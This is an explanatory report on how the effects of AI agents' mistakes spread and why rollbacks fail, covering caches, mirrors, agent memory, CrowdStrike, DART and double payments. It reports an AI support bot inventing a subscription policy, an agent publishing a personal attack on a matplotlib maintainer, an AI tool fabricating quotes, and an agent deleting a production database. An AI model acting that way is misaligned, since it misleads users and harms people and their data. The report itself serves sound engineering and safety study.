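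By design, the program sometimes leaves a mistake in place. Suppose a badly configured server rejects a message and sends a bounce, a notice to the sender that delivery has failed. Once the operator fixes the server, a replay could deliver the message. Brown and Patterson don't allow this, because the sender may have already responded to the bounce by telephoning instead or sending the file another way. The program typically waits four hours before sending the final bounce, so the message can still go through if the operator fixes the fault in that time. Meanwhile, it sends the sender a notice that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying.

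All of this works because the store records what it showed to whom. It has no record of a printout or a conversation, and Brown and Patterson say they don't intend to tackle unsending email on the internet.

### Cursor and matplotlib

Once people start repeating an agent's statement, nobody has a full list of who has heard it. In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI programming tool, were being logged out when they switched between devices. One user emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", which said that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a security feature. Sam was an AI support bot that had made up the policy. It is a very simple example of an agent, since it only sent an email here.

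The user posted about the reply on Reddit. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that other users took the post as confirmation of a real policy, and several announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of it. The correction came three hours later, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. In a Reddit post quoted by eWeek, cofounder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy." He later explained that a security update had caused the logouts.

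A second email from Sam would have corrected only the first user's belief. Posting on Reddit made more sense, because other people had read about the policy there. But the correction didn't restore anyone's subscription, so customers who had cancelled would have had to sign up again. It also didn't resolve every complaint. Fortune reports that some users objected to the lack of transparency, which was still a fair complaint after the company withdrew the policy.

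In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a blog post attacking him personally and, according to Willison (2026), responded with a link to it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without its operator's direction or approval. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it was published.

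The agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity and apologised before that stretch ended, so within 51 hours, but it left the original post online. Deleting the post would have been easy, though it wouldn't have changed the minds of people who had already read it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. This is a rough estimate by the person under attack, but it suggests many readers saw only the agent's side. Shambaugh had spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his account to counter it, and later wrote that this had worked, at least for the time being.

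The apology wasn't always presented as an apology, either. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, a catalogue entry for the agent's post, describes the post as a programmer's story of coming to terms with the charting library.

News coverage of the attack led to another withdrawal. On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about it that included quotes an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The times in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6904* (2026) show that the site removed the article after 102 minutes. In its retraction notice, the site said only that the story "did not meet our standards". According to Shambaugh, some people wrongly took this to mean that the attack itself hadn't happened as reported. The site also issued a statement admitting that AI had fabricated the quotes, but Shambaugh asked it to restore the full article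 and give the specific reason for the retraction.

He asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he also asked GitHub, the site where it had proposed its code, not to delete the agent's account, so that the public could still see what it had done.

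## How do other programs carry an effect past the undo?

A program that has copied a wrong record keeps using the copy, even after the original is corrected, until a new message or read replaces it. In some programs that never happens. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction*, a guide for software designers, warns that when an operation spans several data stores, the designer must make sure it is undone in all of them. An agent's undo button typically restores only the data store the agent changed.

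Suppose a programming agent maintains a small software library and accidentally publishes version 1.5 with a password in one of the files. The registry, the public site that distributes the library, then lists 1.5 as the latest version instead of 1.4. Ten minutes later a developer deletes the release, and the registry lists 1.4 again. The undo looks complete in the registry, but several kinds of program may have read the 1.5 listing during those ten minutes.

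### Streams, webhooks and caches

Many companies pass changes between programs through an event stream, a list of messages that programs can add to but not edit. In some designs, described in Microsoft's *Event Sourcing*, the list is the authoritative record. The only way to undo a change in such a system is to add a second event that compensates for it, according to an older edition of the guide, *Event Sourcing Pattern*. Other programs therefore receive the undo as a new event. A program that starts building products when it receives "version 1.5 published" won't stop when it receives "version 1.5 withdrawn" unless someone has written code for that message too.

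The second message can also go missing. Apache Kafka, a widely used program for event streams, can save space by discarding older messages about an item and keeping the latest. To delete an item, a program sends a message that names it and has no content, called a tombstone. According to Confluent's *Log Compaction*, Kafka discards tombstones too, by default after 24 hours, so a program that falls further behind can miss one. A program that read about version 1.5 on Friday evening, then crashed and stayed down until Monday, might keep listing it after its deletion.

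Kafka's own replicas, the copies of its data on several machines, can have the same problem. Redpanda's *Apache Kafka's log compaction corrupts data. Here's how we fixed it* describes a replica that is offline while the others receive a tombstone and later discard it. When the replica returns, it still has the deleted record, and whether a reader gets that record depends on which replica is in charge. In another case, a replica misses the marker that aborted a transaction and then delivers the aborted data as committed. Reading only committed data, the standard protection in databases, would not help there. These failures require a replica to be offline at the wrong moment. Redpanda also sells a competitor to Kafka, so it has a reason to stress them.

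A webhook, which is more direct than a stream, is a request that one program sends to another as soon as something happens. The registry might send one to a build service, which immediately downloads version 1.5 and builds a customer's website with it. The undo reaches the build service only if the registry also sends a webhook for withdrawals and the build service has code to act on it. The clinic's waiting-list program had the same gap, because the cancellations triggered it but the restore didn't.

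Caches, which are temporary copies that let a program answer faster, may still show the old state after an undo, but they usually update by themselves. A cached page might list version 1.5 for a few more minutes before it expires. A cache can also delay a correction. Google runs a service that stores copies of software written in the Go language. According to the Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database*, if somebody requests a version before its developer has published it, the service may take up to 30 minutes to show the version once it exists. This could delay a repaired version 1.5.1 by half an hour.

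### Copies that outlive the original

Search engines can keep a copy for much longer. Lasso, a security company, accidentally made one of its GitHub repositories public briefly, then set it back to private. The undo worked on GitHub, which returned a "page not found" error to anyone who tried to open the repository. But Microsoft's search engine Bing had already indexed it, and Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot could still retrieve the contents, as TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports.

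Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 and checked which were no longer public. *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a news report that more than 20,000 of these still had data accessible through Copilot, affecting over 16,000 organisations. Lasso traced its own case to Bing's stored copy, not to model training as the title suggests. If one of those repositories contained a password, making the repository private again would not be enough, and the owner would have to change the password.

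Some programs keep copies on purpose. A mirror is a copy of a whole registry, and Google's mirror for Go is meant to keep a release even after its developer deletes it, because other people's programs may need it to build. In *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?*, Binet (2021) asked how to remove unwanted versions, and Jay Conrod replied that a version usually can't be removed once the mirror has it. The developer can instead publish a new version that marks the earlier one as retracted. Go's tools then hide the retracted version and don't upgrade to it automatically. Anyone who already depends on it can still download it, so retraction works much better for a release with a minor bug than for one that contains a password.

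The best evidence on how deletions spread comes from PyPI, the main Python package registry, which removes malicious packages uploaded by attackers when someone finds them. The removal of a package that an agent published by mistake would have to spread the same way. Mirrors quickly copy new packages but receive no formal notice when PyPI removes one, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024). *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72 percent of the malicious releases it examined were still being downloaded long after they were discovered.

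*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports over 4,500 malicious packages on six mirrors, with more than 200,000 downloads. The package count is the sum of the six mirrors' totals, so a package is counted once for each mirror that holds it. The largest total was 1,225, and the number of different packages may not be much higher. Four mirrors had more than 1,000 each, while the ones run by Aliyun and Huawei had one and two, so mirrors can apply removals, although most of these didn't.

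Even a program that detects a removal may keep its copy. *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, a user's request to the developers of a mirroring program, describes a malicious package that the program copied on 6 March. By 7 March the program had detected that PyPI no longer had the package, but the copy stayed on the mirror until 18 March, when the user's operations team came across it and deleted it by hand. The user was asking for a setting to delete such packages automatically, which the program lacked.

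### Agents that remember

Other AI agents may also have read that 1.5 was the latest version. Many agents keep a memory between tasks, and deleting 1.5 from the registry doesn't change that memory. Even if someone tells such an agent that 1.5 was a mistake, it can return to 1.4 only if its memory still contains that number and it can work out that 1.5 replaced 1.4.

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested this with 140 cases in a simulated household. In each case, the memory received an object's location and then a false report that the object had moved. Either immediately or after 32 unrelated events, it received a retraction that marked the report as wrong without repeating the original location. Qin and Lu then asked where the object was, and counted only cases in which the memory had accepted the false report.

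| Type of memory | Correct, immediate retraction | Correct, after 32 other events |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps old versions and can roll back to them | 100% | 100% |
| Can roll back but doesn't keep old versions | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps old facts but can't reopen them (Graphiti) | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps a plain list of every message | 97.9% | 92.0% |

The memory that scored 100 percent stores a link from each new value to the one it replaced, and a retraction follows the link back. The memory without old versions scored 0 percent because it had no other copy of the original location. Graphiti, an existing memory system, also failed, although it still had the original location in every case, marked as no longer valid. It had no operation to make an old fact current again, and it handled the retraction as one more fact. With an immediate retraction, 135 cases counted for Graphiti, but after 32 other events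 only 16 did, because in the rest it had never applied the false report.

A plain list did almost as well as the special design here, but it did badly when an object really moved many times. After eight moves, the agent using the list gave the current location 25 percent of the time, while the agent using the special design still gave it 100 percent of the time. The list did worse because the agent had to work out the order of events from messages sorted by similarity.

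These results probably overstate how well the special design works. The events followed fixed templates, such as an update that an object "has been moved from" one place to another. When Qin and Lu ran a similar memory on natural conversations, with a larger model to extract the facts, it filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings. Old and new values often ended up under different headings, with no link for a rollback to follow. The experiment also assumes somebody tells the agent about the mistake, and it measures only what the agent remembers, not projects the agent has already switched to version 1.5.

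### How long until something reads it?

A simple, illustrative model gives a rough idea of how fast an undo has to be. Suppose *n* programs each read a record at random moments, independently of one another, *r* times an hour on average. If someone undoes a change to the record after *w* hours, the chance that a particular program hasn't read the changed record is exp(−*rw*). The chance that none of the *n* programs has read it is the product of their individual chances, exp(−*nrw*). The expected number of reads is *nrw*.

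If 20 programs each read once every two hours, *r* is 0.5 per hour. An undo after 10 minutes makes *w* one sixth of an hour, so the expected number of reads before the undo is 1.67, and the chance that no program reads in that time is about 19 percent.

| Undo after | Expected reads | Chance of no reads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.08 | 92% |
| 4 minutes | 0.67 | 51% |
| 10 minutes | 1.67 | 19% |
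| 20 minutes | 3.33 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 10 | less than 0.01% |

None of these programs reads the record often, but at least one of them would almost certainly read it within the 20 minutes that the clinic's administrator took to undo the action.

Programs usually run on schedules rather than at random, but this matters less than one might expect. If 20 programs each read exactly every two hours on unrelated schedules, the chance of no reads in 10 minutes is (11/12)^20, or about 18 percent. If they all run at the same moment, that chance is 92 percent, but in the other 8 percent of cases all 20 read the mistake. The expected number of reads is 1.67 either way, so shared schedules make problems less frequent but larger.

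The model does not hold when programs receive push notifications. A program that receives a webhook reads the change within seconds, so if there is even one such program, it will almost certainly read the change before anyone can undo it.

The model also leaves out exposure that continues after the undo. This can happen when the programs feed other programs, which read from a copy that the undo may not reach. Suppose a mirror keeps a deleted release for 11 days, as the one in the bandersnatch request did, and five programs each read the mirror every two hours. They would read the deleted release about 660 times after the registry removed it.

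However, a program can read a mistaken value without causing harm. A web page that displays the latest version number will show the wrong one until the mistake is undone, and nobody may act on it in the meantime. The model estimates only how often programs see a mistake, but the damage depends on what they do with it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest well-measured case of a quickly withdrawn mistake came from the security company CrowdStrike, not an AI agent. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for attacks and regularly receives small files describing new threats. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty file for Windows at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

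Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The average was about 109,000 devices per minute over the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. The update did not affect Mac or Linux machines running Falcon, or Windows computers that were offline during that time.

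The new file required Falcon to examine a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The crash took down the whole computer because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary application.

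The withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet received the file. It didn't repair the others, which had to stay running long enough to download the good version, and many crashed first. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart an affected computer, preferably on a wired connection, which would come up faster than Wi-Fi and might let the download finish before the next crash. If that failed, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete one file. On an encrypted computer, they might also need a recovery key.

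The mirrors in the PyPI cases worked normally and kept a package they should have dropped. The crashed computers would have accepted the correction, but the mistake had disabled the channel for delivering it. An agent could do the same on a smaller scale, for example by changing a network setting that cuts off the server someone would use to change it back.

By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was about 99 percent of what it had been the week before the update. That is practically a full recovery, since CrowdStrike normally sees the number vary by about one percent from week to week.

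Most of the known effects were temporary too. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the computers behind hospital services responded over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they had data for. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. About 58 percent of hospital services recovered within 6 hours, while 8 percent were out for more than 48.

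These measurements can't show whether any patient was harmed, or whether a hospital had a working alternative inside the building. Tully and colleagues also write that every affected computer needed direct manual access. That seems slightly too strong, because restarting fixed some machines and customers could restore cloud servers from an earlier snapshot, though many people did have to go from computer to computer.

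### Could it become a catastrophe?

For an agent's small mistake to spread in this way and cause a catastrophe, meaning losses on the scale of a society that nobody can make good, it would have to spread quickly, reach a great many systems that respond to it identically, and spread faster than anyone could undo it. What was lost would also have to be irreplaceable.

The CrowdStrike update met every condition except the last. It reached millions of computers running the same software within 78 minutes, and the repair took days. But the crash left people's data on the disks, and deleting one file got a computer working again. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals cancelled elective surgeries. The losses that people couldn't get back, such as a day of travel, were serious, but an economy can absorb them.

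If the update had erased the disks instead, companies would have needed backups, and those with good ones would still have recovered, though more slowly. The losses would have been permanent only if the same mistake had also destroyed the backups or reached something that had none. This seems more likely to result from a deliberate attack than from an agent's accidental change to a record.

The diversity of real systems also makes a catastrophe less likely. Less than one percent of Windows machines had the problem, and even among six mirrors of one registry, two were almost free of malicious packages. Identical systems spread a mistake more widely, but they can be easier to repair. The same instructions fixed nearly all the crashed computers, which would not have been possible if each had broken in its own way.

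A delay helps only if it holds back the mistake rather than the correction, and nobody designing a cache can know which it will be. A computer that was off at 04:09 and came on at 06:00 never received the faulty file, but a program that is offline for a weekend can miss a Kafka tombstone, the marker that a record has been deleted.

Checks can fail for the same reason as the thing they check. CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed the faulty file because it, like the file, was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier files of the same type had worked only because none used the 21st value. After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups if nothing went wrong. That protection doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the fault. It would have greatly reduced the damage here because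 the crashes were immediate and obvious, but it would do less against a mistake that takes weeks to show.

AI agents could make identical responses more common. If thousands of agents run on the same model and read the same false record, many may draw the same wrong conclusion, even at companies that otherwise share no software. This is plausible, but none of the cases above tests it.

Irreplaceable loss is the hardest condition to meet, so it makes sense to look for places where a program can cause it without a person in between. Vanlightly mentions financial systems that make incorrect trades, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, and damage to physical systems such as robots. In both, the first program to read a mistaken value can do something that no later message will reverse. A wrong number in a chemical plant's control system might cause such a loss within seconds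 of a single program reading it, without spreading widely.

The CrowdStrike case shows that a mistake withdrawn within 78 minutes can disrupt hospitals across a country. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary agent's mistake would do permanent damage on that scale, because nearly everything that broke could be switched back on. For most records that agents change today, the realistic danger is closer to what happened with the mirror that kept a bad package for 11 days.

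## What happens to other people's work when an agent's action is rolled back?

A rollback can harm other people's work in two ways. Restoring a whole system to an earlier state erases everything people have done since then, as happened to the clinic's 3 allergy notes. Undoing only the step that went wrong keeps the later work, but some of that work may depend on a result that no longer exists, such as an invitation that names a meeting room whose reservation was undone.

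### How much does a restore erase?

If people make *r* legitimate changes an hour and the backup is *a* hours old when an agent makes a mistake, restoring it *d* hours after the mistake erases about *r*(*a* + *d*) of those changes.

Railway, which hosts databases, lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, according to Railway's *Backups*. It also offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously saves the database's log of changes so customers can restore it to a moment between backups. The table assumes 60 legitimate changes an hour and a mistake that falls halfway between scheduled backups.

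| Restore from | Changes lost if restored after 20 minutes | Changes lost if restored after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| A point just before the mistake | 20 | 4,320 |
| Daily backup, 12 hours old | 740 | 5,040 |
| Weekly backup, 3.5 days old | 5,060 | 9,360 |
| Monthly backup, 15 days old | 21,620 | 25,920 |

More frequent backups reduce *a* but not *d*, which depends mostly on how soon someone notices the mistake. Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001) point out in *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* that the longer an attack on a database goes unnoticed, the more useful work is lost by returning to a clean state. A long delay can also increase *a*. Railway keeps daily backups for only 6 days, so a customer who notices a mistake after 10 days has to use an older weekly one.

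The formula counts all changes equally, but a single lost allergy note can matter more than thousands of routine edits.

### What PocketOS had to rebuild

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old. Restoring that backup got the rental firms working again, but without the reservations and new accounts from the past three months.

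On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendar entries, confirmation emails and payment histories held by the payment company Stripe. These copies in other programs made the rebuilding possible, although such copies are a nuisance when the original was a mistake.

The restored database also lacked the accounts of PocketOS's newest customers, but Stripe still had their records and kept billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two systems to take weeks.

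Most of this turned out to be temporary. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the missing data from separate offsite backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Sunday. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer got all its data back. So the case is good evidence of how much work a restore can create, but not of a permanent loss of three months' records.

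Switching to the recovered database could have caused a second, smaller data loss. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS worked from the old backup in the meantime. Any bookings the rental firms entered during those two days were missing from the recovered database, so simply switching to it would have erased them.

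### Later work that rests on a missing result

Restoring a single step avoids these losses, but it can remove what later steps relied on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *DART*, for agents that follow an explicit map of states and permitted moves, much like a flowchart. Their program, also called DART, decides how far such an agent may go back after a failure.

In one example, a scheduling assistant's first subtask is to check three people's calendars and list the times when all of them are free. Its second is to pick one of those times and send the invitations. The list later turns out to be wrong because the assistant had read an out-of-date copy of a calendar. The software can easily roll back the calendar check and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list may not include the proposed time.

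If the new list happens to include that time, no harm is done. But nobody can know before the retry whether it will, so being able to restore an earlier state doesn't show that the result will make sense. Yang and colleagues argue that software for running agents typically checks only whether the earlier state can be restored.

When a subtask fails, DART looks through the checkpoints saved during that subtask. A point in the subtask can be what the paper calls a "recoverable boundary" only if it passes four tests.

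| Test | What has to be true of the restore point | What went wrong without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | It belongs to one identifiable run of one subtask | A reopened time slot matched two runs, and picking the older one would have erased a corrected value |
| Closed | The subtask had reached a finished stage and handed over complete results | The program marked a time slot as finished while its selection was still open |
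| Separable | Restoring it repeats only the failed subtask | Rollbacks discarded later subtasks that had already committed |
| Controllable | The rules for the subtask's side effects permit going back past it | Rollbacks crossed effects that nobody could reverse |

Passing these tests isn't enough, because a later subtask may have already used the result. DART records which data each subtask reads and writes. If a later subtask has read something the failed one wrote, and has committed, DART blocks the rollback. In the calendar example, the invitation subtask read the list of times, so DART won't roll back the calendar check. *Mnemosyne* has a similar rule for records that depend on one another.

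Yang and colleagues prove that some such rule is necessary. If a program rolls back a step but leaves in place a committed later step that used its output, it can't guarantee a correct outcome, because the later step depends on output that no longer exists. DART's version of the rule is stricter than necessary because it lists every item a subtask might read or write, so it may refuse some harmless rollbacks.

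After a refusal, DART reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as always safe but wasteful. However, it seems unsafe in their own example, where a rerun could send everyone a second set of invitations while the first set still stands.

### What the DART experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested DART with language-model agents that planned routes, filled in schedules and diagnosed faults. They focused on 21 cases they call commitment-sensitive, in which recovery has to preserve work that has already committed, and ran each case five times. The alternatives to DART included rerunning the whole task and restoring the failed subtask to its entry point, the state in which it began.

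| Domain | Full rerun: success, actions repeated | Entry-point restore: success | DART: success, actions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 100%, 18 | 0% | 100%, 1 |
| Scheduling | 100%, 29 | 0% | 100%, 1 |
| Diagnosis | 100%, 16.5 | 0% | 100%, 2 |

The action counts are medians. DART also saved time. In scheduling, it typically recovered in about 1 second, compared with 35 seconds for a full rerun.

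The zeros reflect different kinds of failure. In navigation, the entry-point restore went ahead, but the task then ended wrongly. In scheduling and diagnosis, no local recovery took place, so those runs show an agent getting stuck rather than spoiling later work. A cruder method that returned to a broad earlier stage also succeeded in navigation and diagnosis, but it repeated 4 or 5 actions, while DART repeated 1 or 2.

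In the scheduling case that the researchers repeated with models from five families, the assistant had already submitted the schedule and failed while producing the final display. DART did well because it could restore a checkpoint saved after the submission and repeat one action. This doesn't show that it can repair the calendar example, where the faulty step comes before the commitment. In such cases, DART protects the later work by refusing to roll back.

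The researchers then built a comparison system on LangGraph, a popular agent framework that can save and restore checkpoints. In the decisive scheduling case, LangGraph's checkpoint restore had a success rate of 0.00, compared with 1.00 for DART. But LangGraph also scored 1.00 in the commitment-sensitive navigation case, so the zero doesn't show a general inability to recover.

A smaller test comes closest to the calendar problem. An assistant had settled one time slot, and two later subtasks, including the one that finalised the schedule, had used the result and committed. DART refused a request to roll back that slot. With its rule switched off, it allowed the rollback and dropped both later subtasks. The LangGraph restore invalidated the same two subtasks.

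Yang and colleagues audited 47 recovery decisions across five domains, adding data processing and travel planning to the original three. DART admitted 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. It blocked seven because of effects that the rules didn't allow it to cross, and five because a committed step had used the output. All the admitted rollbacks were safe, and forcing any of the blocked ones would have been unsafe.

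These are good results, but the sample is small, with only one block of the second kind in each domain. Even if the 35 admitted rollbacks were a random sample, all of them would be safe about one time in twenty if the true rate of unsafe rollbacks were 8 percent. The researchers also wrote the specifications for what counted as safe. They fixed these specifications before the evaluation, but no independent reviewers labelled the outcomes.

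DART also starts only when a failure is visible, such as a timeout, an error message or a missing input. The clinic's agent would not have triggered it, because cancelling the wrong appointments produced no error. An out-of-date calendar might not trigger it either, until somebody noticed the clash.

People must also review the boundaries, the data each subtask reads and writes, and the rules for its side effects. In the one timed session, an author took 27 minutes to do this for the scheduling agent, which has 12 states and 18 permitted moves. That is a modest amount of time for a fixed procedure that will run thousands of times, but an agent that plans as it goes has no fixed set of states and moves to review.

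### When one agent's undo reaches another's work

Ideally, a rollback would remove only the agent's own changes. Some programming tools appear to offer this through a separate undo for each conversation with an agent, but users have found that it can also undo other changes.

In 2025, a Cursor user had two agents editing different documents and undid one agent's changes. According to the user's bug report, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, this reverted the changes of every active agent. Cursor replied that this was a critical regression and suggested updating to a newer version.

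A reply to a later complaint on the same forum, *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*, explained a problem that an ordinary update may not fix. Several agents work on one shared set of files, and each conversation saves snapshots of whole files. Suppose agent A saves a snapshot of a file and changes its first paragraph, and then agent B changes the last one. Undoing A's work restores the entire file from the snapshot, which also erases B's change. This is the same mistake as resetting an airline's reservation count to 50 after seven other customers have booked.

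Cursor can also undo too little. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a report on a test version from March 2026, describes how returning to a checkpoint reverts only the main agent's changes and leaves in place the edits made by sub-agents it delegated work to. *Bug Report*, a user's complaint about Google's Antigravity, describes a restore button that offers to delete files the agent created or modified after the chosen point.

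Such posts can't show how often people lose work this way. But Cursor acknowledged in its replies that the shared snapshots and the missed sub-agents are known limitations, so these two problems are more than user error.

Cursor advises people to save their work in Git more often and to give each parallel agent its own copy of the project, called a worktree, so that an undo in one copy can't change the others. When the user combines the copies, Git reports any lines that two agents changed differently, and the user chooses which version to keep.

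Separate copies don't remove dependencies, however. If agent A adds a function and agent B writes code that calls it, removing only A's lines leaves B's code unchanged but calling a function that no longer exists.

### Tracking who used what

To remove only a mistake and its consequences, a system needs a record of which later work used the mistaken result. Ordinary database logs record what each transaction wrote, which is enough to restore old values, but as Jajodia and colleagues point out, they don't record what each transaction read.

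*Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) presents algorithms that use this missing information. The repair starts from a transaction that someone has identified as bad. Another transaction counts as affected if it read something written by the bad transaction or by any affected one. The system then undoes the bad and affected transactions and leaves the rest alone. Early versions of the algorithms needed the database to be idle during the repair, but later ones let new work continue.

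The database can obtain the missing information by logging reads as well as writes. Alternatively, someone can study the programs in advance to work out which items each type of transaction will read. Tracking dependencies need not slow the database much. Chiueh describes Phoenix, a version of the PostgreSQL database that does this and undoes selected transactions. It increased response times by less than 5 percent on a standard benchmark and made repairs at least ten times faster than doing them by hand.

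At the clinic, such a system would have kept the 3 allergy notes, because the receptionist had read nothing that the agent changed. It would have undone the 40 cancellations and the 9 new bookings, because the waiting-list program made those bookings after reading about the free slots. That would have cleared the double bookings from the table, but 9 people would have lost their appointments, and somebody would still have had to tell them.

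Dependency tracking can also discard work that the mistake never influenced. In the example from Korth and colleagues, a transaction adds 4 to a wrongly increased number. Simple tracking counts the transaction as affected because it read a bad value, but it would have added 4 anyway. *Rewriting histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) presents a method that reorders the transaction history and can save more good transactions than a dependency graph can.

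Programs that exchange messages can have false dependencies too. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes two senders that share a queue. One sends zeros and the other sends ones, and the receiver crashes when it divides by a zero. Rolling back strictly in order would also undo many of the ones, only because they were in the same queue. Oguchi and colleagues keep a history for each process and each queue, and prove that a rollback can safely reorder messages that don't depend on each other. Their work so far is a formal model for debugging, based on the Go language.

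### Running the later work again

A system can rerun affected work without the mistake instead of discarding it. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that does this for Linux computers after a break-in. Retro tries to get close to the state the computer would have reached with the legitimate actions alone, which is what a sound undo requires.

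While the computer is in use, Retro periodically copies the files and logs what each program reads and writes, along with the inputs and results of each action. After an attack, an administrator identifies the action that started it. Retro restores the files that this action changed and treats the action as if it had done nothing. It then looks for later actions whose inputs are now different, restores what they depended on and reruns them. Their results may change the inputs of further actions, so Retro repeats the process until nothing else changes.

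Much of the saving comes from actions that Retro doesn't repeat. Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file, and Alice later logs in, which makes a program read that file. Simple tracking would treat Alice's whole session as affected. Retro checks whether Alice's own entry, the part that mattered to her login, is the same with and without Eve's change. If it is, Alice's session can stay. Kim and colleagues report that Taser, an earlier system without this check, wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. Telling Taser to ignore certain dependencies reduced these errors but made it miss parts of attacks.

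Retro fully repaired six of ten test scenarios without help. In two others, the user had to confirm that a conflicting login session belonged to the attacker. In the remaining two, the user had to redo some of the affected work by hand.

Retro's logging slows computers down and takes up disk space. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35 percent slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day, though giving Retro its own processor core removed the slowdown. For a computer that constantly compiled software, the slowdown was 89 to 127 percent, and the logs grew by 100 to 150 GB a day. A 2-terabyte disk would hold more than a year of the website's logs, but only two or three weeks of the other computer's. Once Retro has deleted old logs to make room, it can't undo an attack from the period they covered.

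People still have to make some decisions, however much the system logs. If Eve and a legitimate user both changed the same line of a file, Retro prompts the administrator to resolve the conflict. It also pauses when it can neither compensate for nor repeat an action that reached outside the computer. If only the text on a user's screen would have been different, Retro sends that user a comparison of the old and new versions, and the user has to decide what to do.

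Retro predates language-model agents, which would be harder to handle. Because a mistaken record stays in such an agent's context, a tracker would have to count nearly everything the agent did afterwards as affected. Retro's comparison of inputs wouldn't help much, because nobody can easily tell which part of a long context mattered to a given decision. If the agent is run again, it may act differently even where the mistake had no influence. The repair could then replace good work that people were already using with different but equally good work, and they would have to adjust to a change that the mistake never required.

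## Can the undo itself do new damage?

When an agent crashes partway through a task, its software can restore the last checkpoint and let it continue from there. The restore discards the agent's record of everything it did after the checkpoint, but the outside services it used keep theirs. The agent may then repeat an action because its restored state has no record of it.

### Paying Bob twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and sends it to the bank with the request, and the transfer succeeds. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, but a malformed reply crashes the agent. Its software automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the transfer, so it generates a new reference number and pays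 Bob again.

| Moment | The agent's state | The bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Payment still to make | No payment |
| After the transfer | Paid, reference A | $500, reference A |
| After the crash and restore | Payment still to make | $500, reference A |
| After the agent continues | Paid, reference B | $500, reference A; $500, reference B |

The account has lost $1,000, but the agent has recorded only one payment. The mistake isn't visible in the bank's records either, because two transfers with different references look like two separate payments. The restore worked correctly and returned the agent to exactly the state in the checkpoint.

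### Why the bank's duplicate check misses it

Banks expect programs to retry requests, because a program whose connection drops often can't tell whether the bank missed the request or only the reply got lost. Programs usually make the request idempotent by attaching a unique reference number, so that the bank doesn't pay again if it receives the same number twice.

This works as long as the second request carries the same number as the first. An ordinary program can save the number before sending the request, or run on software that records every random value and supplies the same ones after a crash. An agent restored to a point before the number existed has to write the request again and may give it a new number, which the bank would treat as a new payment. Setting the model to avoid random choices doesn't guarantee identical text, because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, small rounding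 differences in the processors can change the model's output.

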